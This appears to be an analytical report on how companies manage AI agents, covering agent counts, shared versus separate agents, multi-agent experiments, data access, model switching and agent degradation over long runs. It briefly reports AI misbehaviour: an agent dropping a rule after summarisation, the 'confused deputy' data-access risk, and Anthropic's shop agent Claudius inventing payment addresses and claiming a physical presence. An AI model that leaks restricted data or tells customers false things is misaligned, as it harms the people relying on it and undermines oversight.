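The main evidence that the number is falling comes from interviews with companies that scored well for their use of agents in a Fortune ranking. Lazzaro (2026) concluded in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that these companies were turning to "fewer, more focused agents". The clearest example is Salesforce. Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products, said it had gone from hundreds of agents to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits.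 "We chased too much all at once and didn't have enough focus," he said.

Salesforce sells agents, so this admission runs against its commercial interest. It is unclear what the "few" refers to. White also said agents were part of work in every department, but did not know how many workflows used them. Salesforce may have cut the number of agents it actively promotes while the total stayed high.

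The other companies in the article did not describe a reduction. Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, said the company had counted its agents in the first year but stopped because the number "wasn't telling me the true story". It now looks at whole business processes. That is probably a better way to manage agents, but it means Kyndryl can't say whether it has more or fewer than before.

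From the start, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on the kind of data agents handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas. One agent processed around $500 million of sales invoices for a single product line in six months. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the agent to other product lines. Its experience supports choosing carefully where to use agents, but it never had hundreds of them to cut.

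Companies can also put many agents behind the few that people talk to, as Walmart did. Royal Bank of Canada's American wealth management business introduced one agent in early 2025 to help its advisers prepare for client meetings and write up notes. By late summer it had more than a dozen, including ones for market news and portfolio analysis. Advisers reach all of them through a single agent, the RBC Advisor Assistant. Peter Herzog, the technical lead, told Salesforce that the bank wanted "what feels like a single-agent experience".

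### Are they moving to fewer platforms or suppliers?

Few companies have a central system for managing their agents. An OutSystems survey of 1,900 IT leaders found that only 12% had a centralised platform to control sprawl, while 94% were concerned about it. OutSystems sells such a platform, and the contrast between the two figures is central to its marketing. *The State of AI Development in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) gives a more moderate breakdown, with 39% "very or extremely" concerned. The other 55% who were concerned were presumably only slightly or moderately worried, which would explain why so few had acted.

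The 12% also has no earlier figure to compare it with, because the survey was OutSystems' first on AI development after almost a decade of surveys about applications. Alexander adds that 96% of respondents wanted one environment for building and managing agents alongside their other software, and 7% had one. People often say in surveys that they would like things to be simpler, and saying so doesn't commit them to anything.

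The 12% is consistent with VentureBeat's median of three platforms per enterprise but doesn't confirm it, because a company can manage all its agents from one place and still run them on several platforms. Alcon is trying to do this. It has begun using Salesforce's Agent Fabric to coordinate and control its 900 agents, and nothing in Salesforce's account suggests that it has retired any of them.

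An organisation that uses three platforms may still rely mainly on one. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported VentureBeat's results for August. Of 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's platform, 52 called it their primary one. Of 45 that used Anthropic's, 17 called that their primary one. Many companies evidently have a main platform and keep others for particular jobs or as an alternative. If they were concentrating their work on the main one without dropping the others, a count of platforms wouldn't show it.

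VentureBeat repeats its survey, but the results vary too much to show a trend. In February, VentureBeat (2026) found that Microsoft was the primary platform for 38.6% of about 70 respondents. Microsoft still led in the results that Plumb reported on 20 August. In the results that Marshall reported a month later, OpenAI led with 33% of 162 enterprises and Google was second with 24%. So many large companies are unlikely to have changed platforms within weeks. VentureBeat probably surveyed a different mix of companies each time.

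Respondents' plans don't suggest that they are settling on one platform. According to Plumb, about two-thirds intended to change platforms within a year, and 53% expected to control their agents through a mixture of systems by the end of 2026. Some of those changes could still leave a company with fewer platforms but, as at Shopify, not necessarily fewer agents.

There is less evidence on model suppliers. Milburn reported that by October 2025 most organisations in Databricks' data used at least two families of models. Databricks makes it easy to switch between models, so its customers may use more of them than other companies do. Still, the figure is evidence against a move to a single supplier.

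### What KPMG and Deloitte expect

Two of the largest consulting firms have published quite different expectations. In *From Agent Sprawl to Enterprise Outcomes*, Shank and Chandrasekaran (June 2026) set out KPMG's case for "a small, governed and trusted set of Superagents". They argue that sprawl happens by default because each team builds an agent for its own problem and nobody designs the whole system. A superagent would take a request, gather the information it needs, and use a shared set of skills to complete the work across several systems. Employees would see one interface, and the company could reuse the skills instead of rebuilding them for every team.

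KPMG sells superagents, which it builds on Google's cloud, and Shank leads its Google Cloud work. The article's examples are also mostly hypothetical. KPMG says that checking a new supplier, which may take 18 days, "could become" a six-hour job, but it doesn't name a company where this happened. In another example, a legal team's agent ran all night summarising its own summaries and used so much shared computing capacity that a different team's agent kept timing out the next morning. A spending limit on each agent would have solved this problem without reducing the number of agents.

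Deloitte expects employees to have more agents of their own. Its *Are organizations ready for personalized AI agents in the workplace?* suggests that personal agents "could reshape how employees work", while raising questions about security, trust, intellectual property and control. In a paper from its alliance with Google, Deloitte also expects employees to become "agent architects" who create and deploy their own AI tools. A company that took this route would need to train thousands of people and set rules for what they may build. Deloitte sells advice on both, and Google stands to gain whichever firm is right.

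The two expectations could both hold, because KPMG is recommending what companies should do and Deloitte is predicting what employees will do. A company could use superagents for work that crosses departments and let employees build agents for everything else. The total would then depend almost entirely on how many agents employees built. At a company of 140,000 people, if only one employee in ten had a personal agent, there would be 14,000 personal agents, and a dozen superagents would barely change the total.

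## When is one shared agent better than several?

Counting a company's agents can't show whether it would be better off with fewer. The usual argument for sharing one agent is that it needs less upkeep than several, which is also the easiest benefit to measure.

### Upkeep

Suppose a company has n separate agents and each needs h hours of upkeep a week. Together they need nh hours. A shared agent needs H hours a week however many teams use it, plus a hours for each team, because someone has to fit it to that team's data and rules. Its total is H + na, so sharing saves time when

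n(h − a) > H

Tarnbrook has 40 agents, and the hours in this example are invented. If each separate agent needs two hours of engineering time a week, together they need 80. If a shared agent needs 40 hours, about one full-time engineer, plus half an hour for each of the 40 teams, it needs 60, so sharing saves 20 hours a week. If each separate agent needs only one hour, together they need 40, and sharing adds 20 hours a week. Sharing saves time from 27 agents upwards in the first case, but only above 80 in the second.

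Better models could reverse consolidation in this way, which is why Shipper expects personal agents to return, but only if h falls faster than a and H. If a new model halved all three, the separate agents would need 40 hours and the shared agent 30, so sharing would still take less time. A plausible guess is that h will fall faster, because much of an employee's work on a personal agent is correcting it and rewording its instructions, and a better model needs less of both. An engineer who looks after a shared agent also spends time on access rights, security reviews and connections to other software, which remain necessary however good the model is.

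H can also be much larger than one engineer's week. Sentry, which makes software for finding faults in other software, has a company-wide agent, Junior, that makes more code commits than any employee. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk in which Sentry's co-founder David Cramer said that Junior had taken thousands of hours and a team of five, and that most companies shouldn't build one. If Tarnbrook spent 3,000 hours building something similar to save 20 hours a week, it would need almost three years to recover those hours. Cramer would start from an existing software framework instead. But Sentry evidently wanted more than lower upkeep. Anyone there, including the sales staff, can ask Junior how a product works, and it reads the code to answer.

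H is fixed in the formula, but it probably grows as more teams join. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares growing agent systems with firms, which have diseconomies of scale as well as economies. With 40 teams, there are 780 pairs whose rules could conflict, and somebody has to notice when a change for one team breaks something for another.

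The formula also treats all hours as equal. An engineer's hour costs more than a clerk's, but Every's employees did not do the upkeep that their personal agents needed. If the same is true at another company, its engineers will work their 60 hours of upkeep, while the 80 hours left to other employees won't get done.

A shared agent platform, like Shopify's, can also save time. Suppose half of the two hours each Tarnbrook agent needs goes on software updates and broken connections, and a platform team can do that work for all 40 agents in 20 hours a week. The remaining work, on the agents' instructions, takes 40 hours. The total is 60 hours, the same as for the shared agent, but Tarnbrook still has 40 agents with their own instructions and permissions.

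### Splitting a task between agents

The arrangement that takes less upkeep doesn't necessarily do better work. Several agents can work on different parts of a task at the same time, and each can use its whole context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) for its own part. But when one agent hands work to another, the second has only the information the first passed on, and the first may leave out something the second needs.

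Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary of the request that omits where the contractor is leaving from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a form that has required fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks if the "departure airport" field is empty.

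An experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how much accuracy agents can lose when the facts are split between them. Five copies of a small language model had to choose between four candidates. All five saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After a discussion, they chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The agents shared all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. In a smaller trial, a somewhat larger model scored 0% when the facts were split and 100% when they were together. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning that the other agents couldn't see. Both models are far weaker than the ones companies now use, so the results don't show how much accuracy a company's agents would lose.

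Agents can also lose a correct answer that one of them has already found. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first agent's answer with the group's final answer on 371 school maths problems that the agents had discussed. The discussion turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only six. *OrchBench* (2026), which simulates different ways of organising agents, likewise found that preserving information between dependent tasks mattered more than the number of agents.

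### An experiment with five designs

The broadest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, at Google and MIT. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
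- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent hands out the work, checks it and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinating agent is in charge, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

Every design had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so a team of agents could not score higher simply by doing more work. The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score, so the 81% gain in financial research is a rise from 35% to 63%.

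| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best design with several agents | Worst design with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Using several agents had an average effect close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect differed very widely between tasks. The financial research divides naturally into parts that can be done at the same time. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third estimates the effect on operations, and the coordinating agent then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these one after another, and tended to cover each thinly.

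Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single search, and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, every message between the agents left less of it for solving the problem.

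Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks the agents got wrong. Averaged across the six benchmarks, independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%. Independent agents did worst on most of the benchmarks, which makes sense because nothing in that design checks one agent's output before it reaches the final answer.

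Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. A single agent's success rate is below that threshold in financial research and above it in Minecraft. The rule also held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for the bug fixes and command-line tasks, though each of those two benchmarks used only 20 tasks. The statistical result behind the threshold was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks. The finding that designs score higher on tasks a single agent already does well remained significant, but it is much less surprising. The 45% figure is better treated as a rule of thumb, and whether the parts of a task depend on one another is probably a better guide.

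The study doesn't identify a best number of agents either. In tests with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them. Total token use kept rising as more agents joined, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a team of four.

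### Do newer models change the result?

The models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including three of the strongest available in October 2026, on 1,514 questions about data spread across files, databases and the web. It compared a single agent with a team in which a planner divided the question, specialists looked for the evidence, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back.

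Splitting work among several agents lowered accuracy for the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by five percentage points on average and cost 1.7 times as much. It raised accuracy for the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by 23 percentage points, but cost four times as much.

The difference seems to come more from the models' habits than from their general ability. Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without looking at any data, even though its instructions told it to look. Adding a planner that required evidence largely fixed this, and GPT-5.5 gained 35 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from a similar score but gained less than one point, because it already looked at the data and failed for other reasons. Sourati and colleagues also tested a single GPT-5.5 agent that had to look before answering, and one that could make as many calls as the team,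 but neither closed more than 37% of the gap with the team.

The strongest models already checked the data, so the planner had little to add, and the verifier did harm. The verifier approved 87% of these models' wrong answers. With GPT-6 Astra, it sometimes rejected good evidence until the team gave up. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, Astra answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer.

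Even with a team's help, GPT-5.5 was less accurate than any of the three strongest models working alone, so a company using it would do better to replace it than to build a team around it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly found that on business software such as ServiceNow, adding a planning agent helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent was consistently more cost-effective.

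BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, is at least one clear exception to Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold. In Anthropic's own results, listed by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several, which cut its failures by almost half. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 84.3% to 88.5%. Both models' single-agent scores were already far above the threshold. Web search is a good candidate for parallel work because agents can follow different leads without waiting for one another.

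Several agents may also have done better because they used more computing power. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both arrangements the same number of reasoning tokens and found that a single agent did as well as several agents or better. They expect several agents to become competitive when one agent makes poor use of a long context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared once the one model could make several attempts and take the most common answer. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical of multi-agent systems, so this doesn't show how often such gains disappear in general.

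A company may not care where the improvement comes from. Paying several times as much for five more percentage points is easy to justify when a missed fact in a merger could cost millions, but not for questions about holiday allowance.

### Dividing a task and owning several agents

These experiments compare ways of dividing a single task, which is a separate matter from how many agents a company owns. Agents that never work on the same task, such as Tarnbrook's agents for invoices and job adverts, have no handoffs that merging could remove. A company with one shared agent would still have all the handoff problems in these experiments if that agent split every difficult request between several temporary helpers.

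The results matter for ownership mainly where work crosses teams. Suppose a customer refuses to pay for a pump that arrived damaged. If sales, the warehouse and finance each have an agent, the finance agent depends on what the other two pass on. A shared agent could read the order, the delivery record and the invoice itself. Cramer takes this approach at Sentry and advises companies to "skip role play", meaning that one agent with the right information is better than several with different job titles. But Sentry is a software company whose most important information is in its code, which one agent can read fairly easily.

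*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that separate agents are easiest to justify when they differ in a real way, such as in their permissions, models, owners or independently verifiable expertise. This test is more useful than counting agents. By this test, Tarnbrook should keep its payroll agent separate, because few people are allowed to see the data it uses. It could probably merge the agents of two regional sales teams, which use the same customer database and differ only in name.

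None of these experiments compared a shared agent with separate ones on the ordinary work of several departments. A shared agent might still do each department's work slightly worse, because it has to choose between more tools and follow instructions written for other people.

### Access to data

An agent that serves a whole company needs access to almost everything. Sentry's agent, Junior, has its own account and email address, so an administrator can connect it to a service once and everyone in the company can use that service through it. This is convenient, but the agent often has access to more information than the person asking it a question.

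In one version of this problem, which security engineers call the "confused deputy", someone without access to a record gets a program that has access to fetch it for them. Language models are poorly suited to preventing this by themselves. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train the models to deal with one user at a time, and that the models can't reliably use information for one person while keeping it from another. If Tarnbrook had a single agent for payroll and warehouse questions, an instruction never to reveal salaries would be weak protection.

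To limit the risk, Sentry doesn't give Junior highly confidential work or let it see passwords or access keys. Ordinary software, not the prompt, blocks any action that skips a required step. Each code change also includes the name of the person who asked for it. Cramer expects every company to need an identity system that covers both the agent and the person using it.

The payroll agent and the warehouse agent can share a platform but have separate permissions, so that only the payroll agent has a connection to salary records. Neither agent can then answer a legitimate question that needs both sets of data, such as how much warehouse overtime cost last month, unless someone arranges it. Alternatively, one agent can take on the permissions of whoever is using it, so that the database rejects a warehouse worker's request for salary records whatever the model produces.

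Memory needs separate permissions too, which companies may overlook. Separate permissions for databases are of little use if the agents share a memory of what was in them. Junior keeps one shared memory indefinitely and adds relevant parts of it to every prompt. That saves tokens, but in a company with stricter divisions, something the agent learned from a finance director could appear in its answer to a trainee.

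### Failures that reach every team

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is down on 1% of days. If Tarnbrook has 40 separate agents that fail independently, at least one will be down on about a third of days, but it will almost never lose more than two or three at once. If all 40 teams share one agent, they will all lose it together on 1% of days. The average loss is the same, but the company is less able to cope with the shared failure because teams can't borrow help from each other when they have all lost their agent.

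People usually notice when a shared agent fails. If it stops working, 40 teams will complain within the hour and the engineers will fix it before anything else, whereas a fault in one team's agent can last for weeks. The worst case is an error that affects every team without stopping the agent, such as a badly worded change to the shared instructions that makes it read delivery dates in the American format.

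A platform can reduce this risk by applying each change to one agent first and keeping the previous version so that engineers can restore it. Reid and colleagues recommend similar checkpoints for long tasks. However, all the agents still share the platform. If its login service fails, 40 agents with separate instructions and permissions will all stop.

### Shared mistakes

Separate agents also give less protection against errors than their number suggests, because agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Using models from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that checked one model's answers simply by comparing them with another's would miss these shared errors.

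Discussion between agents can make them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a model agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 16.4% of exam questions when they debated them, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A person reading the result of the debate would have had little reason to doubt a unanimous answer. Combining two different models made their errors less alike, but a vote between them was barely more accurate.

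Merging agents therefore adds little to this risk for a company like Tarnbrook, whose 40 agents already use one supplier's models. A shared platform can let each agent use a different model and keep agents from seeing one another's answers before giving their own. A fixed rule in the accounting system is often a better check because it doesn't depend on a model.

### Replacing the model

The more a company builds around one supplier's model, the harder it becomes to leave when the supplier raises its prices or a rival releases a better one. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working AI system while keeping the application around it.

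Only 13% of the respondents whose companies had switched an application to a new model said it took almost no effort. For 70% it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and for 36% more than a month. The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% had to rework the application because performance had dropped, or went back to the original model.

These figures may understate the difficulty, because they leave out companies that considered a change and decided it would be too much work. The survey also didn't cover which parts needed reworking, but interviews suggest some answers. PayPal had fine-tuned models, training them further on its own examples, but it had to repeat the work for each new model and now does less of it. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, said that engineers build their software around the behaviour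 of one model, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Box now tests combinations of model and harness together.

With one shared agent, engineers have to switch to a new model only once, but if that model is worse at some team's work, either that team has to live with it or everyone has to go back. With 40 separate agents, switching them all would take 40 weeks even at one week each. New leading models arrive every few months, so some of the agents would probably never catch up. But Tarnbrook could start with the agent that matters least and keep the old model wherever the new one did worse.

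A shared platform can combine these advantages if it includes a gateway, software that sits between a company's agents and its model suppliers. Engineers can then switch an agent to a different model by changing a line of code. The gateway doesn't check whether the agent still works, so each agent also needs a set of test tasks. For Tarnbrook's invoice agent, these could be a few hundred old invoices for which the correct decisions are known, including the compressor invoice that it paid twice. Customers of Tetrate, which sells software that chooses a model for each request, try it with one team first and extend it to others only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

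The same tests show whether a second supplier would work as a backup. If Tarnbrook has never run its agents on the other supplier's model, it could discover during an outage that switching will take several weeks of engineering.

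## Does an agent's work get worse when it is left alone?

Shipper's claim that an agent stops being much use once nobody cares about it concerns a period of weeks or months, but most of the relevant experiments last minutes or hours. Few of them have much to do with whether anyone cares about the agent.

An unattended agent could do worse work because errors accumulate during a single long run, or because repeated edits damage a document a little more each time. Its instructions and connections could also go out of date while the agent itself stays the same. This caused Tarnbrook's duplicate payment, which happened after the supplier changed its billing software.

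### Why long tasks fail more often

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose that a person, or a check in the software, repairs half of the errors before they do any harm. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success becomes

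0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Repairing nine errors in ten would raise it to about 90%, so checking can make a large difference to a long task even when the agent is good at each step. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program does the checking.

The agent in this example is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps that can go wrong. If the agent did 100 separate one-step jobs a day, it would get about 99 of them right every day, whether or not anyone was watching.

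Real errors are not independent, though. They cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent still gets 1% of all its steps wrong, but every error falls in the one run in ten that involves a badly scanned contract. The success rate is then about 90% instead of 37%, but each failed run contains about ten errors. Errors also cause other errors. If an agent misreads a currency at step 5, the wrong figure stays in its context and can spoil a calculation at step 60. An agent's checks on its own work aren't independent of its original errors either, because a model that misread a document once may well misread it again.

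Extrapolating from short tasks could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds at long ones. Clustering makes long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts, but they will succeed less often if steps become less reliable as a run goes on.

### Experiments on long runs

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and analysed 10,664 runs. Three of the kinds were keeping track of account balances, following a variable through a series of changes, and applying a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, which was closest to an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool, and each call revealed only the next link. Software checked every answer, and nobody helped the models.

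These are the results on the chain task for five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A company that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on four-step tasks would have thought it perfect. The percentages are all consistent with 15 attempts each, so small differences between them mean little. Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16-step tasks than on four-step ones, probably by luck.

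Mittal concludes that success follows a "geometric law", the formula above with a constant chance of error at each step. This fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but it fits the chain task poorly for some of the best models. If Qwen2.5-72B had been equally reliable at every step, its success rate would have fallen from 87% at eight steps to 76% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and a model that had made one error rarely recovered. So longer runs gave the models more chances to fail, and their work also got worse during a run.

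One possible cause of the decline is the amount of text that builds up in the context. To test this, Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways: one at a time with the full history visible, one at a time with the history cut short by the software, and all in a single message. Cutting the history short made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Putting everything in one message lowered success overall, but the rate of decline was about the same as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

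The result is good evidence against saving money by deleting old messages. It is weaker evidence that a long context does no harm, because shortening the context also removed the model's record of its earlier work. Too much text could still make a model perform worse, even if losing text it needs does more damage.

The numbers are of little use to a company today because all nine models are old or small and the tasks left no way to correct mistakes. Mittal's projections for real work are also hard to follow. Mittal reports an average reliability of 61% per step. At that rate, the formula gives a success rate of about 2% for an eight-step task, but the study projects 42%.

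*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence does not confirm. Its main counterexample is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can reach 20 million tokens or more. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into what Chen and colleagues call a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. Average performance would therefore appear to decline gradually, even though hardly any single run did.

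The two accounts disagree about how performance declines but partly agree about why. In Vending-Bench, meltdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up, which suggests that a full window was not the main problem.

The best way for a company to monitor an agent depends on how the agent's work gets worse. If quality falls steadily, a manager can schedule checks in advance, for example every 20 steps. If most runs are fine and a few go badly wrong, a fixed schedule wastes time on the good runs and may reach the bad ones too late. An alarm that detects the start of a collapse would be better. Chen and colleagues cite research that found measurable warning signs in coding agents' records before they failed, but they also say that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

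An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. When the run gets too long for the context window, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary. The summary will probably keep whatever the task needs at that moment, but it may drop a rule that has not come up yet. If Tarnbrook had told an agent at the start never to contact a customer's bank, for example, the agent could lose that instruction after several hours without any error message. This is another reason to enforce important rules in software as well as in the agent's instructions.

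### Damage from repeated edits

A document can also get worse when the agent does not. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Laban and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, and their method avoids the need for an expert to mark every edit:

1. They give a model a real document, such as the accounts of a non-profit organisation, and ask for a substantial change. The model might have to split the accounts into a separate file for each type of expense.
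2. In a new session, they ask the model to reverse the change by merging the files in date order.
3. Software compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but lowers the score if 200 g has become 800 g.
4. They repeat this with the damaged document and a different change, for ten round trips or 20 edits in all.

Every edit starts in a new session, so a build-up of earlier context cannot make the model's work worse. The same model makes edit 1 and edit 20, and only the document changes between them.

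| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 15% | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. A short test would have predicted this poorly, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models, the damage kept growing, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended at 59%.

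Large errors, which Laban and colleagues define as losses of at least ten points in one round trip, account for about 80% of the damage. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they occurred in only 38% of runs. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that those runs lost more than 40 points each to large errors, while small errors took away only two or three points per run. Most of Gemini's documents therefore survived nearly intact, and a minority were badly damaged. This is closer to the pattern in Vending-Bench than to a gradual decline.

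Better models also fail in a way that is harder to notice. The weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. An accountant will notice at once if half the entries in a ledger are missing, but may not notice if some of the amounts have changed. A program that compares the totals before and after would catch the change.

Scores varied widely with the type of document. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level for Python code, the only field in which a majority did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Scores were also lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the context raised GPT-5.4's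 score from 72% to 78%.

Giving the models tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested this way scored six points lower on average than without the tools, and GPT-5.4 scored three points lower. But the software around the models was basic, and the tasks deliberately excluded anything a short program could do alone. A well-designed agent that changed only the relevant lines of a file might do much better.

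Companies now use newer models than those tested. The final score rose from 15% to 72% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the newest models will probably do less damage, although these results don't show how much less.

Organisations can also avoid some of the accumulated damage without a better model. If each edit starts from a clean original, errors don't carry over, and Gemini's typical loss is nearer 3% than 19%. This only works when the edits don't depend on one another. Splitting a ledger for the auditors and converting it to euros for a foreign office are separate jobs, so Tarnbrook could do both from the original. Twenty rounds of contract revisions have to build on each other, so someone has to compare the versions.

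### Instructions and connections that go out of date

An agent's surroundings change on a calendar, however many steps the agent takes. Suppose that Tarnbrook's invoice agent relies on eight things outside its control, such as suppliers' invoice formats and the accounting system's login page, and each has a 5% chance of changing in a given month in a way that matters. The chance that nothing has changed after six months is

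0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but the process is clearly real. Every's personal agents went stale partly because of software updates. The company didn't measure how fast this happened, and published measurements of the same deployed agents over months, with and without upkeep, are hard to find. Most research has looked at single tasks. Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers that tested whether agents improve from one task to the next, and those papers studied learning rather than how agents go out of date.

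To find out whether an agent's work was getting worse, a company would have to score it on fresh samples of real work. If the company tested it on the same old invoices every month, Tarnbrook's agent would pass every time while paying new duplicates, because old invoices have old formats and old invoice numbers. Even with fresh samples, a falling score would not show whether the agent had got worse or the work had got harder, though the cause makes no difference to a supplier waiting to be paid correctly.

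Agents may also take over some of their own upkeep. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that coding agents were particularly good at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had fewer visitors, and one had stopped holding them.

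This weakens the idea that every agent needs a dedicated person to maintain it. However, a broken pipeline usually produces an error message. Tarnbrook's out-of-date rule about invoice numbers produced none, and the software treated every payment as normal. Agents will probably take over repairing connections well before they can detect that an instruction no longer matches what the company wants.

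### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's Project Vend is one of the few public cases of an agent that did the same real job over a long period. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had a tool for keeping notes and could search the web.

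Claudius ran the shop badly. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that it sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, so the shop could not receive their money. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, Claudius began selling metal objects at a loss without looking up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

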